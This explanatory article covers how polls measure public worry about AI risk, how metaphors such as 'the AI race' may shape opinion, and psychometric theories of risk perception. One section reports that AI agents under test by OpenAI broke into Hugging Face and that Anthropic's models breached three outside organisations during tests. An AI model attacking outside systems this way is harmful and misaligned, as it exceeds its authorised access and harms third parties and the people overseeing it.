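# Public Attitudes Toward AI Risk and the Effect of Analogies and Metaphors on Them

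## What do researchers measure when they ask how worried people are about AI?

Public attitudes toward AI risk are what people outside the field think and feel about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might do. Researchers study them mostly through opinion polls. In the United States, pollsters were already asking about human extinction in April 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they have since asked about jobs, privacy, children's safety, data centers and regulation. A smaller body of research examines the language used to describe AI to the public. Few people have looked inside an AI system, so politicians, journalists and AI companies describe AI through comparisons, calling its development a race, a chatbot an assistant, and an advanced system a new species or another nuclear bomb. Some psychologists and communication researchers study whether these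 comparisons change what people believe and how much they worry.

Before anyone can answer that, they have to decide what "worried" means, and polls use the word for several things at once.

### Concern, probability, salience and policy support

Concern is how worried a person says they are about an outcome, however likely they think it is. Judged probability is how likely they think the outcome is. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the things they care about or vote on. Policy support is whether they want someone, usually a government, to act on it. Good surveys measure these separately. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 US adults separate questions about their worry, the chance of extinction within 10 and 50 years, a pause on some AI research, and regulation. In the same month YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would cause "the end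 of the human race on Earth", which measures concern but not judged probability. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports whether people say AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. This compares two feelings, so someone who feels both strongly will probably answer "equal".

Marlene, an invented survey respondent, is a 58-year-old bookkeeper in Ohio who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity this century at one in a hundred. When a pollster asks how concerned she is about that, she says "very", because she has four grandchildren and the chance seems terribly high to her. Her top issues at the next election are grocery prices and her husband's health insurance. She would like the government to test powerful AI systems before companies release them, but she opposes a halt to AI research because her firm's new software finally lets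 her get home by six. A journalist could accurately describe Marlene as very worried, doubtful about extinction, indifferent to the issue when she votes, or supportive of regulation.

A respondent can reasonably be concerned about a catastrophe she thinks is unlikely. A one percent chance of losing roughly eight billion people equals 80 million expected deaths.

Real voters show the same gap between probability and salience. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% called human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. The title's "don't care" overstates the result, because voters can care a good deal about AI and still care more about other issues. Measured salience also depends on how pollsters ask about it. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue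 in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters call AI very important to their vote, but they rated 16 issues one at a time and never had to choose between them. AI ranked eleventh of the 16.

Risk researchers have long disagreed about how closely worry follows judged probability. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, reported that the two correlate only weakly, even when people rate both for the same hazard. He argued that rating a risk is an intellectual judgement, while worry is closer to an emotional reaction. Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2000), in *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, questioned 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts and found a closer connection. People who worried more wanted more action, and their worry depended largely on how probable they thought the harm was. Both results may hold, since Sjöberg suggested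 that the relationship differs between abstract hazards and concrete ones that people can sense. AI plausibly includes both kinds, as a neighbour's layoff is concrete and extinction is highly abstract. Either way, it would be unwise to use a figure for worry as a stand-in for judged probability, or the reverse.

Health psychologists make even finer distinctions. *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats* opens with the example of a brain tumour. Someone may know that the odds of having one are extremely low, feel afraid anyway, and also have a gut sense of being vulnerable because the diagnosis is so easy to picture. The term "risk perception" covers a person's judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is, together with the feelings that go with it.

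"AI risk" is also a vague term. A respondent may be thinking of job loss, deepfakes (fabricated video or audio that passes for real), companies harvesting private data, criminals or terrorists using AI, systems that people can no longer control, or extinction. Researchers often use the term "existential risk", which means human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) measures AI concerns with eight items, including an AI robot recommending cancer treatment and AI-generated phone calls that trick people into giving up their social security numbers. Responses to the items are consistent with one another (the scale's alpha, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, is .87), but a high score may reflect worry about medical care and fraud as easily as any larger fear.

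It also matters whether a question is about harm to people in general or to the respondent. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 7 in 10 Americans said they think AI will cut jobs, but only 30% of employed adults said they were very or somewhat concerned about their own job becoming obsolete.

### Metaphor, analogy and framing

The standard account of why metaphors might matter is conceptual metaphor theory, which Lakoff and Johnson (1980) set out in *Metaphors We Live By*. Lakoff, a linguist, and Johnson, a philosopher, hold that metaphor, which describes one thing in terms of another, is part of thought and action as well as language. On their account, English speakers talk about attacking a position, defending a claim and winning or losing an argument because they partly understand arguing as war. If a culture instead treated an argument as a dance to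 perform gracefully together, they suggest, we would hardly recognise it as arguing. Researchers now call war the source, the familiar thing that a comparison draws on, and argument the target, the thing it describes. The match is always partial. People spend and waste time as they do money, for example, but they can't get the same hour back. A metaphor also draws attention to some features of the target and away from others, which Lakoff and Johnson call highlighting and hiding. A debater intent on victory, for instance, may forget that the opponent is giving up time in an effort to reach an understanding.

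They say that their evidence consists largely of linguistic examples. Lists of English expressions are good evidence of how English speakers talk, but weaker evidence that the expressions change anyone's mind, because a person can talk about shooting down an argument without thinking of guns. Experiments are needed to show that the expressions affect what people think.

An analogy explicitly compares two things so that people will draw a conclusion about one from what they know of the other. An example is "Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons by treaty, AI is dangerous in the same way, so governments should limit AI by treaty." Anyone who dislikes that conclusion can point to a difference between uranium and software. Metaphors are harder to argue with because a speaker can use one without giving any reasoning, as when a senator mentions "the AI race" in passing.

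Framing is the broadest of these terms and means presenting a subject so that some of its aspects stand out. A metaphor is one way to do this, but a speaker can also frame without a comparison, for instance by telling factory workers that 90% of them will keep their jobs instead of that 10% will lose them. Different people usually frame a contested subject differently, and some want their frame to prevail. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) applies to AI the idea of a "framing contest" from research on political activism, in which activists and their adversaries defend their own frames and attack each other's, for example by using extreme cases to discredit them.

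### What "the AI race" carries over

The race metaphor describes the development of AI as a running race with rivals (usually the United States and China), a finish line, and a winner. Speed is the quality that counts in a race, so people who use the metaphor often conclude that safety rules are a handicap. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents this use of the metaphor in American politics. One of its examples is Senator Ted Cruz, who announced a 2025 hearing by arguing that the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation and to spare AI developers European-style regulation.

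*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how AI development differs from a race. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but AI capabilities keep accumulating with no finish line. An AI company that speeds up may also help its competitors speed up, unlike a runner, because knowledge leaks. For example, OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had mastered the same approach. The race metaphor also leaves out joint safety standards and an agreed pace, since runners do not negotiate with each other. Verity Harding, in an anthology from the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge, adds that middle powers such as the United Kingdom get sidelined.

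One can also dispute who the rivals in the AI race are. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the actual race is mostly between companies headquartered in the United States.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of a finish line to a belief that spread in US policy circles after ChatGPT. On this view, whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) will seize lasting dominance. If that is correct, "race" is close to a literal description. Arbel and Tokson answer that a lasting lead would require AI that improves itself at an exponential rate, which they doubt. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) takes a middle position: the rhetoric partly reflects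 real competition, but it may also encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Whether the metaphor misleads depends on facts about AI and about the countries and companies building it, so studying the word won't settle the question. Researchers can test separately whether the word changes what listeners think.

### Polls and survey experiments

Pollsters question a sample to estimate what the whole population thinks. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is based on a survey of 1,320 US adults. For a simple random sample of that size and a result near 50%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,320), or 2.7 percentage points. This means that in 95 samples out of 100, the result would be within 2.7 points of the true figure. Annenberg also weights its respondents so that the sample matches the population in characteristics such as age, education and region,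 but weighting makes the results less precise. With Annenberg's design effect of 1.67, the 1,320 people provide about as much information as a simple random sample of 790, and the margin of error grows to 3.48 points. The margin of error doesn't include errors caused by a badly worded question.

A margin of error lets readers judge whether a difference between surveys is larger than chance would produce. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would produce. The share of people who think the government has done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, which chance could easily explain. Neither comparison shows why opinion might have changed.

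It is also hard to tell why two groups answer the same question differently. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used that exact wording. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement, and in 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The wording can't explain the gap, but the people, the year and the setting all differed, and two percentages are not enough to tell which of these mattered. The statement also compares AI to other threats, and the 70% figure doesn't show how many voters would have agreed without the mention of nuclear war.

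A correlation means that two answers tend to go together across people. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked some 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They found that the metaphors, and the perceptions implicit in them, "predict" trust in AI, accounting for about 21% of the variation in trust between people. Those who called AI a thief trusted it less. "Predict" here means that the answers are correlated, which doesn't show that one causes the other. Thinking of AI as a thief may lower trust, but it is at least as likely that people who already distrust AI use the word "thief", or that an experience such as losing commissions as an illustrator leads people both to distrust AI and to call it a thief. Researchers can narrow the possible explanations by comparing people who are alike in other respects. *Public Opinion and The Rise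 of Digital Minds* (2025), which relates trust and perceived risk to support for slowing down or banning some AI, holds constant gender, politics, race, income, education and exposure to AI. But this adjusts only for the differences that researchers measured.

A survey experiment avoids the problem through random assignment. Suppose researchers write two versions of a short passage, identical except that one has "the race to build advanced AI" and the other "the work of building advanced AI", and a computer randomly picks which version each person reads. The two groups will then be roughly alike in occupation, outlook and mood. If their answers differ by more than chance allows, the text caused the difference. To isolate the effect of the wording, the passages must match in every other way. If only the "race" version mentions China, the experiment changes both content and wording, and no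 later analysis can separate their effects.

Suppose 54% of the people who read the word "race" expect AI to transform the economy within five years, compared with 50% of the others. With 500 readers in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 6 points, so the result is inconclusive. With 5,000 in each group, chance could produce a gap of only about 2 points, so the effect is probably real. It is also small, because reading "race" changed the answers of a net four readers in every hundred.

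Respondents in such studies typically answer within minutes of reading the passage, while it is fresh and before anyone has argued against it, so the four-point effect may well shrink after a week of ordinary news. Opinions on AI also change without any experiment. Among people who took both Annenberg surveys, four months apart, answers about AI's overall impact on the country correlated at only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else. However, the experiment could also understate the phrase's influence. Most respondents, including those in the comparison group, had already heard of "the AI race" many times, so the experiment measures the effect of hearing it once more and could miss the effect of years of repetition. Surveying the same respondents again weeks later would show whether the four-point effect lasts. It would not show the effect of all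 the earlier exposure, because almost everyone has already heard the phrase.

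## How worried is the public, and how much does the answer depend on the question?

Most Americans say they worry about AI, even as a threat to human survival. In a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026, 73% of US adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) about this threat. The question, as quoted in Roser (2026), *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Because of the words "could potentially", the 73% includes people who merely can't rule out a catastrophe as well as people who expect one.

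Other pollsters asked different questions that autumn. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico on 13–15 September about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% answered "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

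In November, the pollster Russian Field asked 1,800 adults in Russia whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda reported in *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) that 59% chose "definitely" or "rather" justified and 31% chose exaggerated. However, losing control of AI is a milder outcome than extinction, and respondents could call these fears justified without sharing them.

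| Poll | Who answered | Question, in brief | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian Field, 3–6 Nov 2026 | 1,800 Russian adults | Are fears of losing control of AI justified? | 59% justified, 31% exaggerated | Komsomolskaya Pravda |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, 9–13 Oct 2026 | 2,545 US adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good | Roser |
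| AP-NORC, published 8 Oct 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 Sept 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you about human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat | Quinnipiac University |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 Sept 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Express Tribune |
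| Pew, 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Are you more concerned or more excited? | 52% concerned, 37% middle answer, 9% excited | Roser |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is extinction from AI likely? Is AI a top-two issue? | 27% likely, 6% top two | The Argument |

Roser compared surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos. In all five, more Americans were negative about AI than positive. He used only probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random, and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join and which can produce large errors. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked a probability sample the same question, 3% did. Much of the research on AI and extinction uses opt-in samples, including the YouGov and Rethink Priorities surveys below, so their exact percentages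 are less trustworthy than Pew's or Gallup's.

### Middle answers and definitions

Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked in the spring of 2026 whether AI does more harm or more good, and Gallup found far fewer optimists. In Gallup's (2026) survey of 3,270 adults, 52% said AI does equal amounts of both, 39% said more harm, and only 9% said more good. In Quinnipiac's poll, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good, with no middle category in the results. Among people who took a side, 81% were negative in Gallup's survey and 62% in Quinnipiac's, so a middle answer seems to attract more people who would otherwise say "more good" than "more harm." Quinnipiac also polled by telephone and asked about people's day-to-day lives, so the middle answer may not explain the whole difference.

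The way a question defines AI can also affect the answers. Early in 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI and 41% expected more harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and found that 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities suspects made people think of hostile machines. But Rethink Priorities had also offered more answer options for degrees of good and harm, and the samples were different, so it is impossible to tell from these results how much of the difference came from the definition.

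### "Concerned", "likely" and "impossible"

In its first poll on extinction, on 3 April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The poll drew complaints on social media and in the press. Just before the extinction question, YouGov had asked about a pause in AI development and had mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Also, respondents who rejected the premise as absurd could only say that they were unconcerned or unsure.

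YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens a few days later. It moved the pause question to the end, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and asked how likely each cause was before asking about concern. YouGov skipped the concern question for any cause a respondent called "impossible", as one in ten did for AI. Concern about AI was still 46%, the same as in the first poll.

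This is decent evidence that the original figure was not caused by the question before it. It isn't conclusive, because YouGov changed several things at once and their effects could have cancelled out. A list of doomsday scenarios may have raised concern while the "impossible" answer lowered it. YouGov's results hint at the first effect. Before naming any cause, it asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. Slightly more were later concerned about extinction by AI, even though that is only one kind of extinction, probably because naming a cause makes the danger easier to picture.

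YouGov's questions about likelihood and concern measure different things, although the results for AI were close (44% "likely" and 46% "concerned"). On the same list of causes, 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Perhaps some believers expect the end of the world and don't dread it.

YouGov's "likely" question also had no time limit. When Rethink Priorities added one the same month, far fewer people saw a substantial chance of extinction: 22% called it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within 10. Asked to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a short list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Because people may take "how concerned are you" as a question about probability, Rethink Priorities asked instead how much they worry about AI's negative effects in their daily lives,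 and 72% said only a little or not at all. A journalist in April 2023 could therefore have reported, with reasonable accuracy, either that 46% of Americans feared extinction by AI or that 9% thought it a serious possibility within a decade.

YouGov tested the effect of wording by randomly giving respondents one of three questions about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question mentioned technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But with about 333 people per version, chance could produce a gap of about 7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The earlier poll, which YouGov ran shortly after the open letter calling for the pause, found 69% support with the same wording as the second version. This suggests that the date or the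 surrounding questions also mattered.

### Asking without a list

Pollsters can avoid suggesting AI to people by letting them name dangers themselves. In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42% and pandemics with 37%. The Existential Risk Observatory had asked the same kind of open question and found that 7% mentioned AI in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

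When YouGov gave Britons a list in 2023 and let them choose up to three causes, 17% chose robots or AI. The YouGov and Rethink Priorities surveys differ in year and sample, but their results suggest that the list made a difference. Nearly all of Rethink Priorities' respondents named three causes, while YouGov's mostly picked two, so Rethink Priorities should have found higher percentages for every cause. It did for climate change (58% against 38%) and pandemics (37% against 29%), but its percentage for AI was lower than YouGov's.

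Rethink Priorities offers two explanations, and calls both speculative. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone suggests it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but feel silly writing it down. Its US survey had included a rough check for embarrassment, which was to ask what other Americans thought, on the assumption that people who hide their own opinion will still report other people's honestly. Respondents' median guess was that 13% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 9% said they thought so themselves. The gap is small, and people may overestimate each other's fears, so there is little reason to think that embarrassment hides much. The first explanation fits another British result better. When YouGov (2023) asked what first came to mind about AI, 17% thought of its apocalyptic potential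 and 52% of everyday matters such as jobs.

News reports can also mislead when a survey adds new items to its list. In April 2026 Chapman University added AI to its yearly survey of what Americans fear. Two AI items reached the top ten, with 51.9% of respondents afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics and 49.7% that it would harm the economy. Gazzetta ran a Greek news report titled *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* ("AI entered the 10 biggest fears for the first time"). The title is accurate, but Chapman had never asked specifically about AI before, so the ranking can't show that the fear is new.

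### Forced choices and single proposals

Answers to policy questions depend heavily on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy body, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10–11 June 2026 (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). When respondents had to choose between two policies, 62% to 78% took the side of more oversight, depending on the question. Support for single proposals ranged from 59% to 71%.

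Support was higher in the forced choices, but the policies differed too, so the format may not explain the gap. The closest match between the two formats is a formal review before companies release powerful AI systems. It got 65% support and 19% opposition as a single proposal, and won by 68% to 20% against a "light touch" approach, which is hardly different. The 78% came from a much more lopsided pair, in which one option was mandatory standards, with explicit mention of bioweapons and of AI evading human control, and the other left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. An advocacy group has reason to word its favoured option attractively, and this one did, though it also says openly that the size of the majority depends on the question.

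Support for a ban in this survey depended heavily on the alternative offered. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for banning a local data center fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from a data center with no AI rules to one with safeguards, though the ban was worded identically. An advocate could cite the same survey to claim either that most voters want a ban or that only a fifth do.

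The highest figures came from statements that people could agree or disagree with, such as that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch (86% agreed). Survey researchers tend to distrust this format because some people will agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. An off switch also appears to have no downside. But when Quinnipiac's September poll asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were still in favour, so support for standards seems to be real.

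Support for stopping AI development depends partly on the options a poll offers. When Politico offered two positions, 48% said that AI is "good enough" and development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four, 47% chose a slowdown, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Some of the people who chose Politico's pause would probably have preferred a slowdown.

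### Why don't voters who expect extinction vote on it?

In the poll by The Argument, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and 25% thought so without putting AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely (4% to 11%, allowing for rounding). Among all other voters, between 5% and 6% put AI in their top two. Voters who say extinction from AI is likely are therefore barely more inclined than other voters, if at all, to treat AI as a top issue.

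This is partly because voters could name only two issues. Pew's question had no such limit and produced a much higher figure, which supports this explanation. But the limit can't explain why expecting extinction makes so little difference to whether voters pick AI.

Distance may explain some of that. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical until voters see it in their own lives. They note that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most present. That is suggestive, though it concerns jobs. Rethink Priorities has more direct evidence. In its US survey, expecting AI to do more harm than good was much more strongly associated with daily worry than expecting extinction was. It suggests that losing a job is easier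 to imagine than the end of humanity, and that people may feel more able to do something about it. It also acknowledges that "more harm than good" may be a catch-all for every worry. The answers about 10 and 50 years show that many people place the danger far in the future, but they don't show that this is why voters rank it low.

Another possibility is that many people don't hold the belief firmly. Rethink Priorities warns about "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot because someone asked. The strong effects of time limits and lists fit this explanation, and so does the tiny difference in how the two groups of voters rank AI. If 27% of voters had really concluded that AI would probably kill everyone, more than one in fourteen of them would presumably make it a top issue. No one seems to have tested this by asking the same people twice or asking them to explain their answers,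 so it remains a plausible inference.

Voters may also see no way to express their concern about AI by voting. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on the issue. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, talked about the film *Terminator* and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." This would explain why worried people vote on other issues, but neither poll asked for their reasons.

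### The trend since 2022

Our World in Data notes that long series of comparable questions about AI are rare. Building a trend from different pollsters' results is risky. Fox News found in January 2026 that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, and AP-NORC found 64% in October. Charted together, these results would look like a sharp rise and then a fall, but the differences could easily come from the samples and the wording.

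YouGov's question about the end of the human race is the best repeated measure of concern about extinction. The share of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023 and 43% in November 2023. By late 2024 it had fallen to 36%, as MarketingProfs reported. YouGov (2025) then found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. The 10-point fall is too large to be chance. The later 6-point rise is less certain, because each survey has a margin of error of about 4 points and chance could produce a difference of almost 6.

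Gallup's surveys show a similar pattern. The share saying that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Americans seem to have become less negative after the first alarm about ChatGPT, then more negative again. Pessimism about jobs has also grown recently. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose between 2024 and 2026 in every age group, most among adults under 30 (from 61% to 73%).

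Pew's question about concern and excitement points to a larger change over a longer period. Concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in November 2021 and by more than five to one in June 2026. In 2021, however, Pew introduced the question with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew treats the results as one trend, and the introduction alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

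An even smaller change to a question can make polls in a series hard to compare. In June 2025, YouGov found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be negative, up from 34% in December 2024. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) again found 47%, while the share expecting positive effects had fallen from 26% to 16%. But YouGov had changed the answer options, and 27% now chose "equally positive and negative", whereas 16% had chosen "neither" in 2025. Because of this change, the two polls can't reliably show that negative views held steady or that optimism fell.

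In Britain, the share choosing robots or AI as a likely cause of human extinction rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. No other cause on YouGov's list gained over those last 15 months. The share of Britons expecting extinction in their lifetime stayed at around 10%, so the rise does not reflect greater pessimism about extinction in general.

### Did the summer 2026 incidents change opinion?

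In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. If Jain and Yank-Jacobs are right that public opinion changes once a theoretical danger becomes real, these incidents might have changed it.

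No poll so far can show that recent warnings about AI have made the public more worried. The 73% in Quinnipiac's September poll made headlines, and Quinnipiac introduced it with a mention of "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", but it gave no earlier result for comparison. Quinnipiac did repeat a question about whether AI would do more harm or good in people's day-to-day lives, and the share expecting more harm was 55% in March and 53% in September. If the two samples were about the same size, chance could account for up to 4 points either way, so the results fit anything from a small rise to a moderate fall and make a large rise very unlikely.

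That question is a poor measure of how the incidents affected opinion, though, because a person could be alarmed that AI agents had attacked a software company and still expect AI to be useful at work. Respondents to the September poll were also asked directly which danger concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose autonomous agents. Again, there is no earlier figure, so the share choosing autonomous agents could have been lower or higher before July.

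YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, gives the best hint of a change, but even a clear rise could have other causes. Days before the poll, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development of advanced AI, and data centers had become an issue in the midterm campaigns. Gallup's increase, from 31% to 39%, can't be due to the incidents, because its survey ended on 11 May. Pew's survey also ended too early, on 28 June. Negative opinion was already growing, so any rise in September might only continue that trend.

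The Annenberg surveys come closest to a usable baseline because they question some of the same people more than once. Their summer round closed on 19 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found the next day that its agents had probably carried out the attack. Another round with the same questions could show who changed their minds. To separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the industry's warnings, Annenberg would also have to ask people whether they had heard about each. Even then, people who follow such news may differ from those who don't.

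## What makes a technology feel dangerous to one person and not to another?

Psychologists have studied since the 1970s why people fear some technologies and accept others that kill more people. Most of their explanations predate modern AI, and researchers have only recently tested them on it. Some explain why people fear one hazard more than another, such as nuclear power more than swimming, while others explain why a chatbot frightens one person and not their neighbour. An explanation can account well for differences between hazards but poorly for differences between people, so it matters which of the two a study measured.

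### Dread and unfamiliarity

Researchers using the psychometric approach ask people to rate many hazards and look for patterns in the ratings. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) had experts and three groups of laypeople rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power. The experts' ratings closely followed each hazard's annual death toll, while the laypeople's followed it only moderately. Two of the lay groups, students and members of the League of Women Voters, rated nuclear power the riskiest, while the experts rated it much lower.

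Fear of a disaster explains much of that gap. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous, and over 25% expected at least 100,000 deaths. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment from the same decade, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. But few of the other 29 hazards could cause a disaster, so their ratings needed another explanation.

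Respondents therefore also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether people face it voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it is new, and how much they dread it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together. For instance, hazards that people take on voluntarily also tended to seem well known and controllable. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions that could produce such overlaps, reduced the nine characteristics to two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) is the standard reference for these dimensions. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that seem new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic.

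Laypeople's dread of a hazard was closely tied to how risky they thought it was. For the students and the League members, ratings of dread and lethality, combined with their own estimates of deaths, predicted risk ratings almost perfectly. The experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics.

People can dread something without thinking it likely. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the example of nuclear war, which people greatly dread but consider fairly unlikely.

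A much larger data set casts doubt on the second dimension. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) uses ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI. The main dimension resembled dread and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second dimension explained only slightly more of the ratings than the third, fourth or fifth, and it didn't match unfamiliarity well, because some ratings of newness and uncertainty were related at least as closely to the first. The nine ratings together still explained 82% of the variation in average perceived risk across hazards, so the approach predicts well even if two dimensions are too few.

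### Where do different kinds of AI fall?

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) measured dread and unfamiliarity for generative AI, which they defined with examples such as ChatGPT. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards on scales from 1 to 7. Generative AI averaged 4.39 for dread, slightly above the midpoint of 4 and close to phishing (4.25). It averaged 4.50 for unfamiliarity, almost a point higher than any other hazard.

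Yet the workers rated generative AI the second safest of the seven, at 3.94, while malware got 6.27. Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to have made it feel dangerous. Workers who dreaded generative AI more also rated it riskier (a correlation of 0.47, so dread accounts for about 22% of the differences in perceived risk), but workers who found it more unfamiliar did not (−0.05). AI may have looked mild beside items like malware and identity theft, and might have been rated riskier on a list with bicycles and vaccinations.

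Researchers have also measured how risky people consider other kinds of AI overall. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) had 1,100 German adults rate statements about what AI will do within ten years, on scales from −100 to +100. A positive number means people leaned towards "high-risk". In the table, the dread and unfamiliarity of the last two systems are inferred from how psychologists define those two dimensions.

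| System | Dread | Unfamiliarity | Rated riskiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Measured: 4.39 out of 7 | Measured: 4.50 out of 7 | 3.94 out of 7 (Carbone and colleagues); +2 for an AI helper (Brauner and colleagues) |
| Hiring algorithm | Inferred: moderate, because applicants can't avoid or control it, but it kills no one | Inferred: high, because applicants can't see how it decides | +58 (Brauner and colleagues) |
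| System beyond human control | Inferred: extreme, because it is uncontrollable by definition and could kill many people | Inferred: extreme, because no one has lived with such a system | +57 (Brauner and colleagues) |

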